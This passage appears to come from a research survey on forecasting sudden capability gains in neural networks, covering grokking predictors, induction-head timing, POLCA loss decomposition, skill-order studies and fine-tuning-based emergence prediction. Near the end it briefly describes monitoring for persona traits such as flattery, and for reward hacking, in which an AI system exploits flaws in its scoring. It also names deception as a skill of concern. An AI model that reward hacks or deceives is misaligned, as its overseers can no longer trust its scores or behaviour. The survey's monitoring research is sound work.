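Some early signals concern whether a network will ever generalise rather than when. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, noticed that the training loss often oscillates early in networks that later grok. They trained small transformers on modular addition and on combining permutations, using many pairs of learning rate and weight decay. For each pair, they measured the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps and the accuracy on unseen examples at step 10,000. When mapped across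 the learning rates and weight decays, the two measurements looked similar. In one run, the network had memorised its training data by step 300 and generalised at around step 7,000, so a signal from the first 400 steps would have come long before generalisation.

However, a resemblance between two maps is weak evidence. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the outcome, and anyone training a network already knows these settings. The oscillations would be useful only if they distinguished good runs from bad ones with the same settings.

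*Feature Lottery?* proposes an indicator with a similar weakness. It fits a simple clustering model to a network's activations and tests whether the activations have spread out enough for separate clusters to form. The indicator crossed its critical value almost at once in the paper's grokking runs, including the three without weight decay, none of which generalised within 50,000 steps. It also ended up higher in those three runs than in any run that generalised.

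The paper argues that the indicator and the weight decay together predict roughly when a network will generalise. Most of the predictive power comes from the weight decay. In the main setting, the indicator's crossing came at step 37, give or take 2, while generalisation came at step 8,900, give or take about 860. Because the crossing time varies so little between runs, it can hardly predict which run will generalise first.

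The same paper tests the indicator as a general check on training, in a network that learns from unlabelled images. In two altered versions of the training procedure, the indicator departed from its normal course about eight epochs before the quality of the image clusters did. One version ended with lower accuracy than normal (about 25% against 55%) and the other with higher accuracy (about 70%), so the indicator showed that a run was unusual but not whether its accuracy would be better or worse. These tests used one seed per condition, with thresholds chosen afterwards. The paper warns against quoting the lead times as detection times until someone has measured false alarms over several seeds.

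### Timing from the training settings

The longest possible lead is a prediction made before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the batch size B (the number of sequences per step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence) largely determine when induction heads form. Their fitted equation for the number of training steps is

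U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces that to about 2,200, but the network then processes about 55% more tokens before the heads form. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to the timing. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 over a wide range of settings, and repeating six settings with three seeds each gave similar times.

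Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 small models on artificial text to find out when induction heads form at all. Formation depended on how often a token reappears within a sequence and, more strongly, on how reliably the same token follows it again. If neither was high enough, no induction heads formed, so the equation applies only to data where copying earlier tokens helps prediction.

The equation gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why one seed learns to copy earlier than another or show that a particular run is behind schedule. A progress measure is worth computing only if it provides this information.

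### Signals that depend on knowing the ending

Other measures show the stages of training clearly, but only afterwards. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected. To estimate it, they sampled many sets of weights close to a checkpoint and measured how much higher the loss was, on average, than at the checkpoint. They then smoothed the curve and placed a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off.

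In a two-layer language model, this produced five stages. Until step 900, the model learned to predict the next token from the current one, and then it learned common short phrases. Previous-token heads grew stronger from about step 6,500, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The method found the boundaries between stages without any information about induction circuits, which is an advantage over measures that need a known mechanism. But smoothing uses values from both sides of a point, so a boundary at step 8,500 may not be visible until later in training. A boundary also doesn't show what is about to form, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage.

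A possible earlier sign appeared between steps 900 and 6,500, when the heads that later made up the circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the activations. Their attention patterns had not yet changed. The researchers knew which heads to examine because they had the finished model.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports that its measure separates runs that grok from runs that don't, 100 to 200 epochs in advance. The average curve for the successful runs shows the expected crossing when the runs are lined up by the moment of grokking, but not when they are plotted against ordinary training time. Lining runs up this way requires knowing when each one grokked, so it can't be done for a run that hasn't grokked yet.

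*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how far apart a network's weights end up when it takes the same two gradient steps, each on a different batch, in opposite orders. This distance increased sharply before grokking in 11 runs on translating commands into actions and in 15 runs on counting open brackets. Artificially increasing it also made networks grok earlier, which suggests that it has some causal role.

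At slow learning rates, this warning came after only 3 to 10% of the time to grokking, so an alarm at step 5,000 would be compatible with grokking anywhere between steps 50,000 and 167,000. Xu fits the lead on the command task with the formula 0.149 · t^1.18, but t is the grokking step, which a forecaster doesn't know. The formula also fails for slow runs. It gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for the slowest run, which grokked after only about 115,000. Only two of the 29 runs in these experiments failed to grok, so the experiments provide very little evidence about false alarms.

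### Lead time and false alarms together

Howe's claim that earlier work never scored its warning signals as forecasts is nearly right, but *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) had reported lead times and false alarms together two months earlier.

The method records the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. It then fits a linear model to how these probabilities change over a short stretch of training. When the linear model fits badly, the network may be in transition. The method raises an alarm when the error exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive stretches.

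On new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, the results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in advance | False-alarm rate | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 92% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 50% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 25% | Not reported |

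For the middle rule, the 95% confidence interval for the median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and gave no advance warning of any grokking run.

The paper's headline figure looks much better, with the score ranking a grokking run above a non-grokking one in about 93% of pairs. But if an alarm based on a score catches only 40% of grokking runs at a false-alarm rate of 25%, that score can rank at most 85% of pairs correctly. The figures probably conflict because the ranking uses the whole run, including the transition, while an alarm counts only if it comes before the transition. This would raise the ranking figure because grokking runs are easier to tell from the others once they have started to generalise.

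### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

To test whether a progress measure improves on predictions from the training settings alone, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The networks learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before and stretches of text reappear at varying distances. Because the distances vary, a network cannot copy by position and has to match tokens. Howe counted the copying skill as having appeared when the copying advantage was at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. A nat is the unit of the usual cross-entropy loss, and a gain of 2 nats makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable.

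The networks reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The alarm times and event times had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, about 15% of the training steps up to the event.

A threshold on the training loss (rule A in the example above), chosen with hindsight to work as well as possible, had the same rank correlation of 0.977. Its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm came 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake. The networks' early, weak copying behaviour did not help predict when the skill would appear either, with a rank correlation of −0.03.

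Howe set the intervals by using half of the seeds to measure how much the delay between alarm and event varied. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. Since the event times of all 30 runs covered a range of 1,750 steps, the alarm reduced the uncertainty about sixfold compared with knowing only the settings. The spread was modest, however, as the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set beforehand.

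Howe then froze the whole rule, which predicts that the event will occur 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on networks trained afterwards. In wider networks whose data contained less repetition, the event fell within this interval in 10 of 10 runs. With a newly generated language, it did so in 9 of 10. Every alarm came before the event. A rule that is right only about 75% of the time could plausibly succeed in 10 of 10 runs, so these tests show that the rule works on new runs, but not that it is right exactly 90% of the time.

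### Blocked runs, and a language that defeats the simple rule

The first experiment also included 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repeated stretches, so copying had no benefit. The other five used one-layer networks, which can't form the circuit. None of the 15 triggered an alarm. In the ten without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

Howe had expected false alarms in those ten runs, but there were none, because a network can predict the next token in this language from the current one alone. Without repetition, a previous-token head therefore doesn't improve its predictions. The lack of false alarms depended partly on the language being unusually simple.

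Howe next built a language designed to make the simple rule fail. In it, the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so previous-token heads are useful by themselves. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs, where the induction circuit couldn't form, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The remedy was to require both the previous-token head and an early rise in copying behaviour at the same evaluation before the alarm went off. Neither signal was reliable alone, and the behaviour signal went off wrongly in two of the ten runs that did learn to copy. Together they raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the runs that succeeded, they ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

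For language models, the failure is at least as important as the remedy, because natural language resembles the second language more than the first in that the previous word often helps predict the next one. A previous-token head in a language model is therefore weak evidence that induction will follow. The remedy also needs more testing, since zero false alarms in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Howe's 33 blocked runs produced no false alarms when the appropriate rule was used for each language, which lowers that limit to about 9% if we treat the runs as comparable.

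### From a fixed delay to a proportional rule

The 975-step delay between alarm and event can't be a general law. The delay became 2.27 times as long when Howe halved the learning rate and 2.35 times as long when Howe halved the batch size. A fixed delay had passed its first two blind tests because the changes in those tests happened to leave the overall speed of learning about the same.

The ratio of the two times was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, with a range of 73.9 to 89.8%. Turning this around gives the rule

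event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step,

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. A warning at step 5,000 therefore implies an event near step 5,950, and probably between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The fixed rule would have predicted steps 5,825 to 6,125. The proportional interval is about four times as wide, which is the price of covering more settings.

Howe found this ratio only after looking at the 80 runs, so it needed a separate test. With a new learning rate and an interval fixed in advance, the prediction was right in all 5 runs, and the actual ratios were between 1.16 and 1.23.

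Some of this regularity is expected. If a change in the learning rate makes everything happen half as fast, the alarm and the event both take twice as long and their ratio stays the same. The similarity of the ratio across languages is more surprising, and Howe has no established explanation for it. The exact ratio depends on where the thresholds are set. With an alarm threshold lower than 0.10, the alarm would come earlier and the ratio would be larger.

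Howe's ratio of 1.19 is close to the 1.24 that Dong found for the Pythia language models, although the models and thresholds differed. This gives the proportional rule some outside support, but it isn't a replication of Howe's study, which seems to have no independent replication or published critique so far. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before each test, which makes later changes visible, but no outside body registered them. All the language-model forecasts concern one skill, and researchers already knew its precursor.

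### How forecasts failed in grokking

Howe developed the scoring method on 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. The results on these runs were far less consistent. The most instructive failure involved the weight norm, which normally shrinks as a network learns to generalise.

In ordinary runs on handwritten digits, the weight norm gave useful advance warning of generalisation. Howe then tested it on runs in which an intervention held the norm at values where ordinary networks never generalised. These networks generalised anyway, and the median warning time fell to zero. The weight norm had predicted generalisation only because the two were usually correlated.

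A forecaster that combined several signals failed in the same way. In ordinary runs, it had a median lead of 10,400 steps and controlled false alarms best. It did so partly by checking the weight norm, and the intervention made that check useless. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps' notice under the interventions, but it was more prone to false alarms. Combining this measure with weight-norm limits taken from earlier experiments, rather than fitted to the training runs, preserved a lead of 12,400 steps.

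Weight norm can also lag behind grokking without any intervention. *ILDR* (2026) compares the distance between classes in a network's activations with the scatter inside each class. In one experiment, this measure gave a signal 1,300 steps before grokking, while the weight norm gave one 400 steps after grokking.

Other forecasts in Howe's study failed too:

- In modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms at or below 5%. Some blocked networks looked further advanced than successful ones did before their events.
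- Thresholds fitted to arithmetic didn't work for handwritten digits, or the other way round.
- A measure that needed no labels at first had a lead of 34,200 steps. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to respond mostly to the interventions themselves.

The last measure's failure is a reason for caution about other spectral measures, which summarise how strongly a network's internal activity varies in different directions. *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposes spectral warning signals based on an analogy with heat capacity in physics, and applies them to four kinds of transition. According to Howe, the paper reports no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler signals. Without these, the paper's evidence alone can't show whether its signals work.

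### What public checkpoints can and can't test

Howe also examined checkpoints from language models that other organisations had trained on ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, about ten times its starting level. The copying advantage was still only 0.022 nats at that point, but it was 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint used, after about 2.1 billion tokens.

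The same order appeared in two generations of OLMo models. After 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copying advantage of 0.71 nats. Its copying advantage passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion tokens. OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copying advantage after 1 billion tokens, and its next checkpoint was at 21 billion.

These results support the order of events in real language models, but they can't test a forecast of the timing. All five Pythia models used the same batch and context size, and copying appeared in all five between the same two checkpoints. Their recorded event times are therefore identical, so a constant predicts them as well as any measure could. The OLMo-2 event could have happened anywhere in a gap of 20 billion tokens, so almost any prediction would fit.

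Howe's results provide a rough check on the equation from Aoyama and colleagues. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the equation predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 0.8 billion tokens, somewhat before the rise that Howe observed. The OLMo result fits less well. Aoyama and colleagues excluded these models because they expected the transition to be over by the first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, yet Howe found that copying was still weak at 8 billion. Different definitions of the transition may explain some of this gap, since a head can begin to match tokens well before the whole model gains 2 nats from it.

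A direct test would need many runs with the same settings and closely spaced early checkpoints. The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied meet the first requirement, with ten seeds per model size. But if their early checkpoints are as far apart as those Howe used, all ten seeds could learn to copy between the same two checkpoints.

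## Could these measures warn of sudden gains in large language models?

Howe forecast one skill with a known precursor, in networks small enough to train dozens of times. Large language models lack these advantages. Their loss averages over so many skills that a sudden gain in one hardly changes it, and for most skills nobody knows the component computations. Developers also often train a large model only once, so they have no comparable runs from which to estimate how long before a gain the warning usually appears.

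Some researchers have tried to get around these problems by searching a training run for sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. Others use weak models to predict what stronger ones will be able to do.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, start from the idea that many sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth loss curve. Plotting the loss for each example separately reveals some of these drops. But if an example requires several skills, its curve mixes several drops. Their method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), therefore also splits each example's loss by the direction in which the weights move.

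A direction in weight space specifies how all the weights change relative to one another, such as one rising while another falls by half as much. Suppose training moves the weights by 0.10 along one direction and by 0.15 along another. On a particular example, the loss changes at a rate of −2 per unit along the first direction and +1 along the second. The first movement contributes −0.20 and the second +0.15, so the loss falls by only 0.05. The ordinary loss curve shows this net change, while POLCA measures the two contributions separately.

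The full procedure has five steps:

1. At regular intervals, find the direction along which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out whatever the earlier directions already cover.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the gradient along the direction by the distance the weights moved along it between two checkpoints. Add a small correction for curvature.
3. Add up these contributions over training. This gives one "projected loss" curve per example and direction.
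4. Discard the directions along which the average projected loss was higher at the last checkpoint than at the first, because these mostly capture oscillation.
5. For each remaining direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

A breakthrough in a curve f occurs at the step t where [f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)] is largest, with Δ set to 100 steps. A group of examples has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times falls after the ordinary loss has flattened out.

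This definition has two weaknesses. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the result as the start of a breakthrough, but for a falling loss, the expression as printed is largest where the drop levels off. The definition also sets no minimum size for a breakthrough. Every curve, even one of pure noise, has a step where the expression is largest, so the count of hidden breakthroughs means little without a control.

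### What POLCA recovered

In the first test, a transformer with 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers examined 5,000 output digits and counted a breakthrough as hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss was flat. They knew which digits required a carry, so they could check whether any group consisted mainly of those digits.

| Way of splitting the loss | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
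|---|---|---|
| By example only | 51% | 0% |
| By example and single weight | 79% | 2% |
| By example and random direction | 90% | 3% |
| By example and direction of sharp curvature (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

The ordinary loss curves separated the digits by their position in the answer but not by whether they needed a carry. In random sums, the tens digit receives a carry 45% of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5%, so a group in which 51% of the digits needed a carry is about what we would expect by chance.

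The comparison somewhat favors POLCA. The middle column gives the best result over all groups, and POLCA's groups came from up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss gave a single set of groups. The same number of random directions reached 90%, so the carries become visible along almost any set of directions. The choice of direction matters much more for the last column. If noise had produced the late breakthroughs, random directions should have shown about as many as POLCA did.

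The second test used a model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter in step 4, and 22 of these had at least one group that fit a simple grammatical pattern. One group was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two groups moved in opposite ways. One contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and the other contained similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list. The ordinary loss on these groups stayed smooth.

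The language result is weaker evidence than the result on carrying in addition because Wikipedia text doesn't come with correct labels for the skills involved. The researchers refined the labels by hand. Grouping the Wikipedia examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. The researchers tried single weights and random directions only on the addition task.

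POLCA currently works only after training has finished. The filter needs the last checkpoint, the grouping needs complete curves, and finding the largest value of an expression requires all the values. It also needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition test) and curvature estimates. Kangaslahti and colleagues name both requirements as obstacles to using it on larger models.

A version that used only past checkpoints would remove the first limitation, but it still wouldn't give much notice, because projected loss drops when the model learns the skill, whereas a previous-token head forms earlier. POLCA is more promising for discovering which skills a model learns abruptly, so that researchers know what to look for in the next run.

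### A common order of skills

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) begin with a list of skills instead. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", capitalizing a letter, or translating a word. Another 38 tasks chain such operations. For example, "run" becomes "RUNNING", and the Spanish "hola" becomes "olleh", which is "hello" reversed.

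They ran these tasks on public checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. They then compared the order in which models passed this threshold on the tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, averaging 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Amber and Crystal, two models trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and code, still had a correlation of 0.87.

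The agreement depends on how one defines the moment of learning. With a threshold of 50% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.86. It fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score on the task, and for one pair of models it was only 0.09. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of its low best score early, without having learned the task.

The way unlearned tasks are ranked may also raise the correlation. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last in its order. If two models fail to learn the same hard tasks, the correlation rises, although this shows only that the tasks are hard for both. Far fewer tasks tie for last when the threshold is relative to the model's own best score. Part of the agreement therefore probably reflects which tasks the models learn rather than when they learn them.

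Howe had a similar problem with relative thresholds. He first defined the copying event as reaching half of each run's maximum copying advantage, but an outlier late in one Pythia run made that definition useless, so he switched to a fixed threshold.

The model usually learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts (54 of 76 cases), but it learned the composite before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order were random and there were no ties, a composite task would come last in a third of cases. Ties also count towards the 54, however, and they are likely because the checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart. At that spacing, all skills that appear in the first few billion tokens, such as copying with an induction circuit, seem to appear at the same time.

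All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involved finding a first letter. The simple task is to find the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite tasks use the first letter of a single word, so they may not contain the simple task. This is a caution for anyone monitoring the parts of a skill, since the parts a person would name need not be the ones a network uses.

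A stable learning order supports only a weak forecast. If a model has learned to translate words but can't yet do multi-step arithmetic, the order suggests what may come next. We can't tell from it whether this will take 10 billion tokens or 500 billion, because a rank correlation doesn't measure the distances between events. Baherwani and colleagues found that timing also varies between seeds. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule, but this requires earlier models that learned the same tasks.

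### Predicting one task from the others

Liu and colleagues also predicted the whole accuracy curve of a composite task without testing the model on that task during training. For each task, they averaged the model's activations just before it began its answer, which gave a list of numbers representing the task. They then predicted the accuracy on a held-out task c at step t as a weighted sum of the accuracies on the other tasks:

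predicted accuracy of c at t = w₁ · (accuracy on task 1 at t) + w₂ · (accuracy on task 2 at t) + …

The weights depend on how similar the tasks' representations are, and they stay the same at every step.

Across 26 held-out composite tasks, the average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the prediction for translating a French word into English capitals had a squared correlation of 0.99 and an error of 1.7 points. The prediction for the reverse task, translating an English word into French capitals, had a squared correlation of only 0.51 and an error of 6.8 points.

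It is easier to score well on the squared correlation than on the error. A prediction that rises from 0 to 40% while the true accuracy rises proportionally from 0 to 80% gets a perfect 1. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so even a crude prediction can score well. The error is more informative. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks as references, the squared correlation for the largest model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, while its error grew from 10 points to 24. The error increased for every model, by an average of 13.5 points. Performance on the simple tasks is evidently not enough to predict how well a model combines them.

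The method doesn't forecast future scores, because its prediction for step t uses the other tasks' scores at that same step. It also can't represent a task that the model never gets right, because the representations come only from prompts that the model answered correctly. The researchers removed tasks whose accuracy barely changed during training, most of which involved reversing a word. Those tasks could have shown whether the method gives false alarms by predicting a rise that never comes.

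### Fine-tuning a weak model to preview a strong one

Another approach predicts performance across model sizes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ask whether models that still perform at chance on a task can be used to predict when stronger models will succeed. They fine-tune the models, meaning they train them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a lower level of capability than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning examples lower that level further.

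They measure a model's strength by its pre-training loss L, since models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks. Unfinished checkpoints of one model can therefore stand in for a series of smaller models. Accuracy follows a flat line with a bend:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the accuracy at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the model starts to improve. With D fine-tuning examples, the bend lies at

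E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. They then predicted the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would begin to succeed by setting D to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. They then withheld the stronger 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early the prediction still worked. The last column of the table gives the equivalent result for a single run of fixed size, where compute is proportional to the number of training steps.

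| Task | Compute at which the skill appears, relative to the compute behind the earliest successful prediction | Equivalent point in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 23% of the way to the skill |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 26% |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 53% |

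Howe's alarm for copying came 84% of the way to the event, so fine-tuning could give much earlier warning if this translation holds. Snell and colleagues didn't test the translation on later checkpoints of the same run, and the two methods concern different skills.

Their 0.1-nat criterion for success is also looser than it sounds. In another experiment, they applied the method to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that improvement would start at a loss 0.15 nats lower, which corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range from 250 to 500 billion. A difference of 0.15 nats can therefore mean a model more than four times as large. Closing the same gap takes less extra compute for smaller models,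 but 0.1 nats is still a wide margin. Nobody can check the APPS prediction, because Meta didn't train a larger model on the same data.

The tests also don't measure how often the method predicts a gain that never arrives, because Snell and colleagues chose four tasks on which larger models were known to succeed. Measuring that would require applying the method to tasks on which larger models kept failing.

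It is also unclear why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that ordinary training would bring later, or it may expose an ability that the model already has but doesn't show when prompted. The image models that Park and colleagues studied were an example of the second. For a dangerous skill, the distinction matters less than it does for the theory, because anyone with access to the weights could fine-tune the model in the same way. The fine-tuning result would therefore already show what the present model can be made to do.

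Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as the long sequences of actions that AI agents carry out. That is a serious limitation for composite skills. They also note that their method predicts ahead by a factor of about four in compute, far less than the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for tasks on which models were already improving.

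### Measuring success rates close to zero

If a model already succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a more sensitive test might show progress without any fine-tuning. PassUntil, the method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), samples a model's answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

Suppose the true success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A test with 100 attempts would most likely record zero successes both times. Sampling until the first success would take about 10,000 attempts at the lower rate and about 1,000 at the higher one, which would reveal the tenfold improvement.

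The method requires many attempts, and its estimates are noisy. For efficiency, the paper sets r to 1 or 2. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.0001, half of all estimates would be below 0.00007 or above 0.00035, so finding a reliable trend requires many questions. The method also needs an automatic way to check answers, and it helps little when guessing often succeeds, as in multiple-choice tests.

Finer measurement can't remove every jump. Snell and colleagues still found a bend on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. When that probability stays at the level of guessing, researchers have no early trend to extrapolate.

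Later work has reported predictions that reach much further than a factor of four, but on easier questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a 2025 collection of models trained on 25 different text datasets and built for choosing between them. Measures based on the probability of correct answers made several benchmarks "over 80% predictable" with 0.01% of the final compute. Predicting which of two datasets will produce the better model doesn't require knowing when either model will acquire a particular skill.

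*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also describes proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose results correlate with abilities that appear later. Like subtask losses, they require someone to first find an easier task that leads to the harder one.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Jones and colleagues estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query in a small sample. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate to a thousand times as many. The method can warn of rare behaviour in a finished model before millions of people use it, but it doesn't predict what further training will add.

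### What a useful warning would need

Researchers can name the parts of copying, and even then Howe had to combine two signals to avoid false alarms. Few other skills have parts that researchers can name, though Barez and colleagues describe two candidates. In models that fill in missing words, attention heads that follow sentence structure formed before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing this attention delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the models got better at producing those facts. For translation or multi-step arithmetic, researchers have only the parts that a task designer would choose.

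Checkpoints must also be close enough together to catch a precursor before the skill appears. In the proportional rule for copying, the event came at least 11% later in training than the alarm. To guarantee one checkpoint between them, each checkpoint must come no more than 11% later than the last. About 66 checkpoints would then cover training from 1 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The Pythia models have 154, but most are 1,000 steps apart. Training length doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a precursor and its skill can both appear in that gap, while late in training the checkpoints are closer together than necessary. Better spacing would easily solve this problem, although one checkpoint between alarm and event leaves no time to confirm the alarm.

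Negative examples, runs in which the skill can't form, are harder to obtain. Howe argues that monitoring requires them and that no public collection of models provides them. His own 33 blocked runs are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 9%. At that rate, someone monitoring 200 skills that a model will never acquire would get 18 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 blocked runs without a single false alarm. That many runs are feasible with small networks but hardly with large ones, and a rate measured in small networks may not hold for large ones.

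Work on data filtering could supply a few larger examples. According to Barez and colleagues, a team led by O'Brien trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text, and the filtered models didn't acquire the knowledge related to biological hazards that the team had removed. The team aimed to make models safer, but researchers could also use such models to test whether a supposed precursor of that knowledge rises even when the knowledge itself can't develop.

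A signal also has to stay reliable when training changes. Howe's grokking forecasts failed when an intervention separated the weight norm from generalisation, and a warning could fail in the same way if a developer changes the data or the optimiser between models.

Even within one run, the network's internals shift. Barez and colleagues report that a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another, because the directions that represent a given quantity drift. Different attention heads can also take over a computation. A measure tied to one head or direction may therefore fall while the skill stays the same. Howe avoids part of this problem by taking the highest score among all the relevant heads. In the smallest Pythia model he examined, with 70 million parameters, this score for induction still fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so monitoring must account for skills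 that fade as well as skills that appear.

### Monitoring in practice

Barez and colleagues describe how developers could act on such measures during training. Developers would choose a quantity to monitor, set an acceptable range and a response in advance, and measure the quantity at each checkpoint. If it left the range, they would change the data or the training method, or return to an earlier checkpoint. They would then test whether the unwanted skill was gone and stayed gone. According to the survey, no published system carries out this whole process at scale, though a survey of publications can't show what developers do internally.

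The closest examples concern fine-tuning, where runs are short and developers know what to watch for. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. Developers can use the vectors to identify training examples that would strengthen a trait and to counteract the trait during fine-tuning. The survey also describes a model that predicts reward hacking, in which an AI system gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The predictor uses measurements such as how far the system has moved from its starting point, and it ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't about 82% of the time. Both methods monitor an already described tendency in a model that already has most of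 its abilities.

### Skills that nobody has named

The best argument for expecting useful warnings is that models learn many tasks in a similar order. In the Pythia and OLMo models, the previous-token head came before copying, as it did in Howe's small networks. If other skills also have precursors that recur across models, researchers could identify them in small models and then watch for them in large ones. People can also name many of the skills that cause concern, and Snell and colleagues mention deception, biological risks and malicious software. For a named skill, researchers can write test questions, fine-tune weak models, and filter the data to create negative examples.

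Restricted losses, subtask losses, probes and component scores can't warn of a skill that nobody has thought of, because someone must first decide what they should measure. POLCA and the local learning coefficient don't require this, but they can only show that something has changed, and in a large model something is always changing. Even in the small network that learned to add, more than a third of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after the loss had flattened. If every such event in a language model set off an alarm, nobody would know which alarms mattered.

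Some sudden gains may not involve a new mechanism. If a task takes 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate for the whole task from 8% to 61%. A measure designed to detect new circuits could miss this gain, but tracking the success rate per step would reveal it in advance. For such long tasks, better tests of behaviour may give more warning than any measure of the network's internals.

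If people can name a skill but no model yet has it, researchers have no finished network to study. Fine-tuning might help. If researchers can use it to teach the skill to a weak model, they can study how that model does it and then look for the same parts in a larger model during ordinary training. This would work only if both models solve the task in the same way, which remains to be tested because Snell and colleagues don't know what fine-tuning changes inside a model.
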